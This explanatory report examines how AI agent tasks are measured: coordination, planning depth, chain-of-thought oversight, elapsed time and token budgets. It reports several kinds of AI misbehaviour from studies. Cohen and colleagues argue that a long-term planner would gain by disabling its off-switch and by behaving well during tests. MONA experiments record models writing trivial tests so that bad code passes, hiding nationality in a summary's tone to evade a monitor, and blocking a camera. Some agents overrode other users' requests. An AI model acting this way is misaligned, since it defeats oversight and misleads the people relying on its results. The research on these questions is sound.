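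Cursor, a company that makes programming software, had less success with locks. Its agents held them too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. By Amdahl's law, twenty agents would get that speedup if 30 to 47% of the work couldn't be done in parallel, but much of the waiting here came from the locks rather than the work itself.

Leaders and shared records help teams of agents coordinate. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using a shared database to claim tasks and pass on notes. Much of the work had already been split up, since the agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 supporting results from an earlier proof. The first attempts in that earlier project failed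 because the agents lost track of what others had done. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), agents build and revise their own shared map of subtasks and their dependencies.

Using more agents usually also takes more tokens. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* says that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, because agents duplicate context, exchange messages and summarize their results for one another. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' serial tasks, teams with assigned subtasks used 5.8 times as many tokens on average for a speedup of 1.13. The thousand-agent proof is an exception. It used a third as many output tokens as the earlier project, but it also had a newer model and a head start.

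Coordination gets harder when the agents have no common boss. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as equals with their own goals.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied that situation in four simulated settings where several users shared a resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results when agents shared a budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped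 with group food orders. That rule adds a step to the sequence, but it rescued more failed orders than running them again did.

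## How many steps ahead an agent plans

A task's planning depth is how many steps ahead an agent must work out before it acts. This is separate from the task's serial depth, which is how many turns it needs in sequence. A task may need a hundred turns in sequence with almost no planning, while a puzzle that takes only one turn may require the agent to plan twenty moves ahead.

### A trail of links and a maze

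Suppose an agent has to follow a chain of 100 web pages, and it learns each page's address only from the page before. The serial depth is 100, but the planning depth is one, because on each page the agent only has to find the link and open it.

Suppose the agent has a full map of a maze. The first room has two doors, and every door locks behind the agent. One door leads to the exit in twenty moves, and the other leads to a dead end. The agent has to trace the route for twenty moves on the map to know which door to open. It can then send all twenty moves in one turn, so the planning depth is twenty and the serial depth is one.

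How hard it is to plan depends on the number of choices at each step as well as the depth. This maze has only two routes to check, but if every room had three doors, there would be about 3.5 billion routes of twenty moves.

Knowledge can also replace lookahead, so planning depth depends partly on what an agent already knows. An agent that knew the exit was always on the left could choose the left door without looking ahead. More generally, an agent that can exactly evaluate each possible next position never has to look more than one step ahead.

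### Greedy choices and lookahead

One way to measure a task's planning depth is to find how much lookahead an agent needs to choose well. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compares several ways of choosing an action. A greedy agent takes the action with the best immediate score. An agent with shallow lookahead simulates a fixed number of steps and takes the action that leads to the best total score.

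Suppose one action earns 5 points now and nothing later, while another earns nothing for two steps and 10 points on the third. A greedy agent and an agent that looks two steps ahead both take the 5 points. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the 10, so getting the 10 points requires a planning depth of three. Keeping several partial plans doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that ranks them by points earned so far may drop the best one early.

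This method needs an accurate way to simulate what each action leads to. Games provide one, but most real tasks don't.

### Puzzles with known solutions

Solution length seems like an easier measure of how far ahead an agent plans. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Planning ahead matters in ordinary Sokoban because a careless push can trap a box for good. But the benchmark uses only straight corridors, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between, so the solution is to keep moving in the same direction. Models had to write out the whole sequence without trying any moves, and their accuracy dropped on solutions longer than about 25 moves.

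Monti and colleagues' results point to trouble with counting, rather than the limit on forward planning that they suggest. The corridors contain no wrong turns, and most errors came from miscounting. Accuracy improved only modestly when GPT-5-mini could describe the puzzle to a planning program and have it find the solution. The descriptions were almost always valid, but many didn't match the puzzle, apparently because the model had misjudged the corridor's length. The program did all the searching in those runs, so a lack of lookahead can't explain the failures. As in the running-sum experiment, models can fail at a long sequence even when they don't have to plan it.

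### Four-in-a-row

A better test is whether an agent's choices depend on what it foresees. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board. For the 14 models whose full written reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to turn the reasoning into a tree of the moves and replies each model had considered.

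On average, a model's deepest line of play was between 1 and 3.5 moves long, counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated 4 to 6 moves for human players, but the comparison is rough because that research inferred depth from the moves people made. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no detectable difference to how often a model won.

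The researchers then tried to predict each model's moves from its tree. A full-tree formula used everything in the tree and assumed that both players would choose their best replies. A short-sighted formula scored only the position right after each candidate move. The short-sighted formula predicted better for every model analyzed. When the two formulas disagreed and one was right, the short-sighted formula was right 1,236 times and the full-tree formula 512 times.

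The researchers also deleted parts of the written reasoning from three models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced that rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Also restoring the paragraphs that looked further ahead lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

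The models seem to have barely used the lookahead they wrote out. However, a paragraph about a move's immediate consequences could contain a conclusion from deeper analysis, such as that the move is safe. The study also covers only one game and models that are now old, so it can't show how far current agents plan.

### Plans inside the model

A model might also plan without writing anything down. To look for such plans, researchers train probes, which are small predictors meant to extract information from a model's internal activity. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which probes found good moves up to three moves ahead in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, and the sequence of box moves in an agent that played Sokoban.

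Probes of language models have found less foresight. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models as they reasoned through 12 kinds of task. One task was to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy in predicting the answer stayed near 50%, no better than chance, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. On easier tasks, the probes found rough hints of the answer early.

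Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly work from one step to the next. But the counting task shows only that the models hadn't computed the answer in advance. They could still have planned to go through the digits one at a time.

Probes can also find information that a model doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet. In the larger models, a probe at the line break could often predict the word that would end the second line, about eight tokens later. To test whether the models relied on this information, Ma and Rui replaced the internal activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the swap changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In every other model, including Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, the swap had almost no effect. Those models still took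 the rhyme from the end of the first line.

A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the researchers trained a separate probe for each distance ahead, but the probes gave no stable picture of long-range structure.

### Working without written reasoning

Hidden planning matters to people who oversee AI systems by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If a model has to write down any long plan, a reader has a chance to notice a harmful one. This check becomes less useful as models become able to plan more without writing it down.

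In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) applied METR's method to mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every nine months. At that rate, the best models would reach a horizon of about nine minutes by the end of 2026.

METR's horizons for agents that can reason in writing have doubled in less than half that time. If both trends hold, the longest tasks models can do will increasingly depend on written reasoning, which is good for overseers. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and Greenblatt's human times are Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a typical participant in a US mathematics competition would take. A problem that takes a person several minutes may require calculation rather than planning, so Greenblatt's horizon measures hidden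 reasoning in general.

### Opaque serial depth

Another approach is to calculate how much hidden reasoning a model's design allows. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can interpret, such as written text. Unlike the serial depth of a task, it counts operations inside the model.

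The calculation breaks the model into simple operations, each combining at most two numbers, and finds the longest chain in which each operation depends on the result of the one before. Multiplying each of four inputs by its weight takes one step, because the multiplications can happen at the same time. Adding the four results takes two steps, first adding them in pairs and then adding the two sums. In general, adding n numbers this way takes about log₂ n steps.

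For the largest Gemma 3 model, the depth is at most

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 steps, and the total at the model's maximum length is 11,662. This is an upper bound, because a shorter chain might compute the same result. It also doesn't mean that the model can plan 11,662 moves ahead, since even a simple judgment may take many of these operations.

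The measure is more useful for comparing designs:

| Design | Longest computation outside readable text |
|---|---|
| Transformer, the standard design for language models | One pass through the model, growing slowly with text length |
| Recurrent network, which carries hidden information from token to token | Grows in proportion to text length |
| Model that reasons in hidden states instead of words | One pass multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
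| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No fixed limit |

COCONUT feeds its hidden state back into its first layer instead of writing words. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a thousand steps of this would give it a thousand times the opaque serial depth of a single pass.

The result depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines a block of text over repeated passes. The model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can't interpret the states between passes, but 1.1 times if they can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no precise definition settles such cases.

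They also point to a result in complexity theory that supports reading the chain of thought. If widely believed conjectures hold, some planning problems cannot be solved by a short chain of operations, however many run in parallel. A model with limited opaque depth would therefore probably have to write down part of a long plan. But the four-in-a-row results suggest that the plan a model writes down may not determine its choice.

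### Long-term planning as the hazard

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that sufficiently capable long-term planning is itself dangerous. Their main case is an agent trained by reinforcement learning that plans over long periods far better than people do. If its goal is to maximize its reward, and people may withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove their control when it gets the chance. They extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general.

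For example, suppose an agent earns one unit of reward a day and expects people to switch it off after 100 days. Disabling the switch would take ten days, during which the agent would earn nothing. If it cares only about the next 30 days, obeying earns 30 units and disabling the switch earns 20. If it cares about the next year, obeying earns 100 and disabling the switch earns 355. Disabling the switch becomes the better choice once the agent looks more than 110 days ahead.

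The agent must also be able to find and carry out a plan for disabling the switch. An agent is less dangerous if it wants reward next year but can't work out how to secure it, or if it plans very well but cares only about its current task.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing would reveal the danger. An agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to behave well during a test, because passing gives it more opportunities later. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and require reporting.

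The argument is strongest for an agent that maximizes long-term reward. Training a model with rewards doesn't guarantee that it will pursue reward itself, and a language model may have learned to care about finishing the task or following instructions. Still, being switched off would interfere with many long-term goals, so an agent can have an incentive to avoid it even if it doesn't pursue reward.

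### Training on one step at a time

If the danger comes from agents that learn to plan for future reward, developers could change what training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors actions that increase the total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are later rewards, and γ determines how much later rewards count. An action can therefore pay off by making a later reward easier to get. MONA instead uses

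r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the current step will be later. The overseer supplies the foresight, so the agent can learn useful first steps without any credit for what it gains afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which bad code could pass. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

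In the second setting, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and skeptically for an English one, and the monitor didn't notice. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information.

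The third environment was a simple grid world where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera with one box so they could score with both boxes. The MONA agent pushed one box in and stopped. When the researchers made the overseer's judgments less accurate, the agent had to optimize over more steps to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some settings gave good performance without the cheating.

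The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made a decision, and the researchers based approval on that decision. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and the cheating returned.

These results support MONA's basic idea, but both experiments with language models had only two steps, and the longer plans appeared only in a toy world. MONA also removes a training incentive to plan ahead, but not the ability to do so. A model may have learned to pursue long-term goals elsewhere, just as models trained to predict one token at a time can write coherent paragraphs.

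MONA may also reduce performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that experts first thought was a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and see it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### Harm without planning

Current measures can't settle which agents would fall under a ban on sufficiently capable planners. A move that an agent has memorized looks the same from the outside as one it worked out. An agent's written reasoning may contain lookahead that doesn't affect its actions, and a probe may find information that the agent never uses. Controls on resources such as computing power would avoid some of these problems, but they would also cover systems that plan badly.

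Sequences of actions are easier to observe than plans. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. This would cover agents that do harm without planning, but a long sequence may involve almost no planning, as when an agent waited 81 turns for Alex Turner.

That agent also did its damage without planning far ahead, by renaming an account and writing to the wrong person. MONA doesn't prevent such single-step failures. In the programming experiment, a model could still cheat in one step by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can detect such cheating more easily, provided each step is small enough for them to evaluate. But a small step can still do serious harm, since deleting a database may take only one command.

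## Elapsed time and tasks that are mostly waiting

A run's elapsed time is easy to record but a poor measure of a task's difficulty, because an agent can spend most of a long run waiting for a program to finish or an email to arrive.

### Where the time goes

An agent's elapsed time includes the time the model takes to generate text, the time its tools take to run, the harness's processing and any waiting for outside events. The share of each depends heavily on the kind of work. *SPORK* (2026), *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) and *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured how much of the elapsed time went to tools.

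| Work | Share of time spent on tools | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Using company databases | 16% | *SPORK* |
| Searching and reading web pages | 37% | *SPORK* |
| Coding | 39% | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* |
| Answering questions from a local document collection | 62% | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* |
| Operating a desktop computer | more than 70% | *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* |
| Automated research, mostly running experiments | 90% | *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* |

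The first figure is partly artificial, because the researchers made every database call take at least two seconds.

Other measurements found that the model takes a larger share of the running time, such as the 71% to 98% reported in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026). *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that tools took between 13% and 48% of the time, depending on the tasks and the harness, and that the harness itself took up to 9%. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), starting the agent and its isolated workspace took 31% to 48% of the time, which is left out if timing starts at the agent's first action.

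A few slow tool calls can take up most of a run's time. According to *TraceLab* (2026), 70% of the tool calls in Claude's coding sessions took less than a second, and together they made up less than 1% of tool time. Calls longer than a minute were 4.9% of calls but 92% of tool time. The number of actions is therefore a bad predictor of how long a run takes.

Idle retries are hard to spot in a breakdown like this. An agent that keeps checking for a reply looks busy because it spends its time generating text and calling tools. The same would be true of the agent that announced 81 times that it was waiting for Alex Turner.

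### Why the same run can take 15 minutes or 30

METR doesn't report how long agents take to finish its tasks, because the time varies greatly with the company that runs the model and the exact setup.

Suppose a model has to write 60,000 tokens and its tool calls take ten minutes. At 50 tokens per second, the run takes 30 minutes. If another provider runs the same model at 200 tokens per second, the run takes 15. The agent does the same work in both cases. A faster computer would shorten the tool time, while an overloaded provider could stretch the run to an hour.

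Running tools in parallel also saves time, but often not much. *SPORK* found that only 15% to 25% of tool calls in two benchmarks could run at the same time as the call before them, presumably because the rest needed that call's result.

### Runs that last days

Reports of new models often mention how long an agent worked. According to Build Fast with AI (2026), Claude Fable 5 spent up to eight days per run on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and a record that dozens of people had built up over months.

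The 82% is much better evidence of difficulty than the eight days. To test an idea in this contest, an agent has to train a model and wait for the result. If experiments took 90% of the time, as in the automated research above, the agent was active for only about 19 of the 192 hours. Hardware that trained models twice as fast would then have cut the run to about four and a half days without making the research easier.

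The Decoder reports that, according to the payment company Stripe, Claude Fable 5 finished a migration in a 50-million-line codebase in one day, while a full team would have needed more than two months. This is more informative than elapsed time alone because it compares the agent's time with human time. But the human time is only an estimate, since no team did the work, and a migration may consist largely of similar edits that several agents can divide among themselves.

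An agent that watches an inbox for two weeks runs longer than either of these, but it may only have to recognize one sender's name.

### Polling, schedules and triggers

Watching for an email, a price change or the end of a training job is almost entirely waiting. An agent can poll, which means checking repeatedly. It can also stop and have a timer restart it at a set time, or have other software watch for the event and start the agent when it happens.

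An agent that polls more often notices events sooner but uses more tokens. If an event can happen at any moment and the agent checks every p minutes, it notices the event p/2 minutes late on average. Halving the delay doubles the number of checks. Token use can rise much faster than the number of checks if the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every check. The table assumes an eight-hour wait in which each check adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation.

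| Time between checks | Number of checks | Average delay | Tokens read with full history | Tokens read if each check starts fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 480 | 30 seconds | 115 million | 480,000 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 5 minutes | 1.2 million | 48,000 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 30 minutes | 36,000 | 8,000 |

Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* reports that agents commonly fail either by giving up after a few checks or by checking so often that they fill their context window. Its remedy, SentinelStep, estimates how long to wait between checks and adjusts the interval during the task. It also saves the agent's state after the first check and restores it before each later one, so the conversation doesn't grow. The success rate rose from 5.6% to 33.3% on one-hour tasks and from 5.6% to 38.9% on two-hour tasks. Those percentages would fit 1, 6 and 7 successes in 18 attempts, so the test was probably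 small.

A scheduled wake-up works well if the time of the event is known, such as a ticket sale that opens at ten. ChatGPT and Claude Cowork both let users schedule tasks. But for an event that can happen at any time, a recurring schedule is just slow polling, as Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026) point out in *SentinelBench*. If a training job crashes ten minutes after it starts and the agent isn't scheduled to check it until morning, the hardware sits idle all night.

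Event triggers use almost no resources while the agent waits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool that watches files, logs and scripts and alerts the model to changes. But a trigger fires only on events that somebody specified in advance. If a training job freezes, a trigger waiting for its final log line will never fire, so triggers also need a time limit.

### SentinelBench

Maldaner and colleagues built 100 monitoring tasks in ten imitation websites, including an email service, a stock-trading app and a job board. A script changes each site over ten minutes. In 38 tasks, the agent only has to watch for an event and report it, such as a stock reaching $500. In another 42, it has to act, for example by applying for any new job that mentions a certain skill. In the remaining 20, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end. Without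 these 20, an agent could pass many of the tasks by always reporting the event after nine and a half minutes.

Each agent had one of two waiting tools. The `sleep` tool pauses the agent for a number of seconds it chooses. The `wait_for` tool takes a description of the event and a time limit. Ordinary software then compares the page's text with an earlier copy once a second, and queries a model about the change only if the text differs.

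| GPT-5.4 | `wait_for` | `sleep` |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 10-minute tasks | 75% | 68% |
| Median cost, 10-minute tasks | $0.23 | $1.17 |
| Success, 40-minute tasks | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost, 40-minute tasks | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time, 40-minute tasks | 55 seconds | 39 seconds |

The 40-minute tasks were the same 100 tasks with the events played at a quarter of the speed, so the agent had to wait longer but had no extra work. With `sleep`, the cost still rose fourfold, and 12 more tasks failed. Most of the failures came from agents that stopped too early, sometimes after stating that the event had not happened yet. With `wait_for`, the cost doubled and six more tasks failed, though the extra failures could be due to chance.

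The cost difference arose mainly because agents with `sleep` checked too often. In the ten-minute tasks, they usually paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all. They reacted 16 seconds sooner as a result, but few people would pay ten times as much for that when waiting for an email.

On the tasks that required action, however, GPT-5.4 succeeded 50% of the time with `wait_for` and 60% with `sleep`. A likely reason is that `wait_for` reads only the open page, and in some of these tasks the information was in conversations that the agent had to open.

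Agents can also lose track of what they are waiting for. An agent can handle "tell me when this post has 100 likes" just by looking at the page, but for "tell me when it gets 100 more likes" it must also remember the starting number. With `wait_for`, the older GPT-4o succeeded on 50% of tasks of the first kind and 23% of the second. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the second kind than on the first.

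All three models in the test are now old, so the success rates probably understate what current agents can do. Most of the events in the tasks leave a lasting trace, which makes them easier to catch. An email is still in the inbox an hour later, but an agent that checks a price every half hour has a one in six chance of seeing a five-minute drop.

### A clock that runs while the model thinks

In many simulations, time does not pass until the agent acts. *ARE* (2025) gives the example of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business where each day's events arrive in one batch in the morning. An agent in Vending-Bench can think for as long as it likes.

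*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage. The benchmark simulates a smartphone with email, messaging, a calendar and other apps, and its clock keeps running while the model generates text. In one task, the agent must ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes.

GPT-5 had the best overall score of the models tested when it reasoned at length, but it completed none of the time-sensitive tasks. When the researchers stopped counting the time it spent generating text, it completed 34% of them. The same change raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 8% to 27%. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5's success rate on ordinary multi-step tasks from 32% at the lowest setting to 69% at the highest, but lowered it on time-sensitive tasks from 5% to zero.

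When a task has a deadline, elapsed time is part of the difficulty, and the score depends on the provider as well as the model. Faster chips could raise the score without any change to the model. To keep outages from distorting the results, Froger and colleagues paused the simulation while they waited for a response, then moved the clock forward by a matching amount.

### Results that arrive late

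An agent can work on something else while a tool runs, but then it has to keep track of which results are still missing. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) notes that developers trained agents to take turns, so agents don't readily work this way. The paper's method lets a model run several lines of work at once without extra training.

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models two or three unrelated tasks at a time and delayed the results of their tool calls. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed every task in a set only 38% of the time. A typical mistake was to continue a task before the result it depended on had come back.

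GPT-4.1 got 67% of the individual tasks right. If its successes were independent, it would complete 45% of the pairs and 30% of the triples, which is about what happened. Independence is therefore enough to explain the drop from 67% to 38%, though handling several tasks at once may have lowered the 67% itself.

In *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a main agent handed out parts of a task to helpers and received their results either one by one while it kept working, or all together at the end. All nine models did worse when the results arrived one by one, with average success of 26.0% compared with 29.7%. The difference is modest, and the helpers' work also varied between the two versions.

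Some of the results were out of date by the time they arrived. In one task, the agent agrees on a price of $42 and saves the agreement, then receives an older offer that it should ignore. Stale results can be harder to recognize. If one helper reports that all tests pass and another then changes the code, the report no longer proves that the current code passes, even though the report itself hasn't changed.

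Zeng and colleagues also scored how well agents handled each late result, from 0 to 100. The best agent scored 45, while reference solutions scored above 96. Agents did worst with duplicate reports, averaging 9, and with helpers that failed, averaging 12. These averages count runs in which the agent finished before the result arrived as zero. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every result raised their scores by only about three points.

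### Agent-hours

When many agents work at once, elapsed time leaves out most of the work. Four agents that run for two hours, for example, use eight agent-hours.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows how much elapsed time can differ from total agent time. A group of about 10,000 agents proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, 88 hours after the first agents started. The total was at most about 880,000 agent-hours, or a hundred years of nonstop work by one agent, and probably less because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the effort.

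In the same effort, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. The larger run took less than twice as much elapsed time but may have used 176 times as many agent-hours.

One agent might not have found the proof in a hundred years, and a million agents might not have found it in an hour. OpenAI had different groups try different approaches, so much of the work presumably led nowhere. Some steps also have to happen in order. The 88-hour figure depends on what counts as the end of the run, since another model needed 17 more hours to write the proof in a form that a computer could check.

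The same distinction applies to OpenAI's figures for its own researchers. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is 24.8 agent-hours spread over several agents, not three days of research done by one agent in a day. By October, according to The Rundown AI, the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 agent-hours, which could mean nearly six agents running during office hours or about two running around the clock. More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at their usual daily peak.

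These figures show that researchers use agents far more than before, but they don't measure how much the agents achieve. If the figures include waiting time, an agent that watches a training job overnight adds a full workday for a few minutes of activity. OpenAI's researchers were delegating more of this kind of monitoring to agents.

### What running time does measure

Running time measures how long an agent's access lasts. An agent that watches a mailbox for three days may act only once, but it can read and perhaps send email the whole time. Anyone who writes to that address during those days can try to influence it. Neither a count of actions nor human completion time would reflect this exposure.

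Elapsed time also limits how much an agent's surroundings can change unnoticed. Suppose an agent reads a price at nine, asks its user for approval and gets it at noon. If it then buys without checking the price again, it acts on information that is three hours old. The relevant time is the gap since the last check, which can be shorter in a week-long run than in one that lasts an afternoon.

Agent-hours are more useful for estimating how much there is to supervise. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages in less than four days. At ten seconds per message, one person would need 7,500 hours to read them all.

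A task can involve a long wait without long exposure to risk. An agent watching for an email can usually do so with read-only permission, then receive permission to reply when the email arrives. Event triggers reduce exposure further, because the model doesn't need to run until there is something to do.

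## Tokens and inference budgets

Unlike clock time, the number of tokens in a run does not depend on the hardware or on how long the agent waits. Harnesses log tokens automatically and providers charge for them, so token counts are available for almost every run.

### What a token total includes

Input tokens are everything the model reads, including instructions, tool results and its own earlier replies. Cached input is the part the provider processed in an earlier call and can reuse, usually at a lower price. Reasoning tokens are what the model writes while it works through a problem, and output tokens make up its replies and tool requests.

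Input makes up most of the total when a harness resends the whole conversation on every turn. If each turn adds c tokens, the model reads c tokens on the first turn, 2c on the second and nc on turn n. The total is

c + 2c + … + nc = c·n(n+1)/2

If a model rereads the whole conversation at every turn, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, it reads 10.1 million tokens over 100 turns, although the final conversation is only 200,000 tokens long. Over 200 turns, the total would be 40.2 million.

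The cost grows more slowly because most of this input is cached. Suppose the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each turn, and the provider charges the prices below.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 200,000 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| Cached input | 9,900,000 | $0.50 | $4.95 |
| Output, including reasoning | 50,000 | $25.00 | $1.25 |

The run costs $7.20, but the same tokens would cost about $52 without the discount for cached input. Output is half a percent of the tokens but 17% of the cost, so a token total that doesn't separate the types of token is a poor guide to either the price or the amount the model wrote.

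### Context windows and long tasks

A run can use far more tokens than fit in the model's context window. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 30 million tokens per run on software tasks, although the smallest context window among their models was 200,000 tokens. Whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier turns with a summary.

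Summaries also reduce the total. If the harness in the 100-turn example condensed the conversation to 4,000 tokens after every 25 turns, the model would read about 3 million tokens instead of 10 million. With regular summaries, input grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns rather than to the square of that number. But an agent may use some of the saved tokens to recover details that the summary left out.

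In Vending-Bench, an agent has to order stock and keep track of deliveries over runs that exceed 20 million tokens. Each decision is simple, but staying consistent over many of them is difficult. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, every model in the benchmark's original evaluation had runs that went off course because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops.

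The 20 million tokens alone are not enough to determine how many decisions the agent made. An agent that rereads its full history every turn and adds 2,000 tokens each time reaches that total after about 141 turns. If the harness keeps every prompt at 30,000 tokens, the agent reaches it after about 667 turns.

### How a token limit can lower a time horizon

An agent that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it could have finished with more. This affects long tasks most. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the successful runs that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The tokens needed rose as human completion time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that took humans ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens.

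AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise much more steeply with task length than its own estimate. If an hour-long task needs 1 million tokens and token use scales with task length to the power of 1, a 40-hour task needs only 40 million.

The token limit greatly affects measured horizons. When AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the 80% horizon of the best models on its cybersecurity tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster at the higher limit. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, and 60% faster growth would shorten that to about 2.9 months.

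The lower limit, 2.5 million tokens, may explain almost all of the 2-hour figure. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. At that rate, which surely varies between tasks, 2.5 million tokens would run out on any task that takes an expert longer than 1 hour 40 minutes.

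Evaluators can check for this by plotting success against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if, at the limit, it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens.

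Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, according to AISI's researchers, removing the token limit would push success rates too high to calculate a reliable horizon. A horizon can't be estimated well if the agent passes nearly every task, so AISI would need harder tasks as well as larger budgets.

### What agents gain from larger budgets

AISI and Irregular, a security company, tested how much further agents could get with more tokens or turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

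AISI found a similar pattern in longer simulated attacks. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. Better models also completed more steps on the same budget. At 10 million tokens, the average on the corporate network rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

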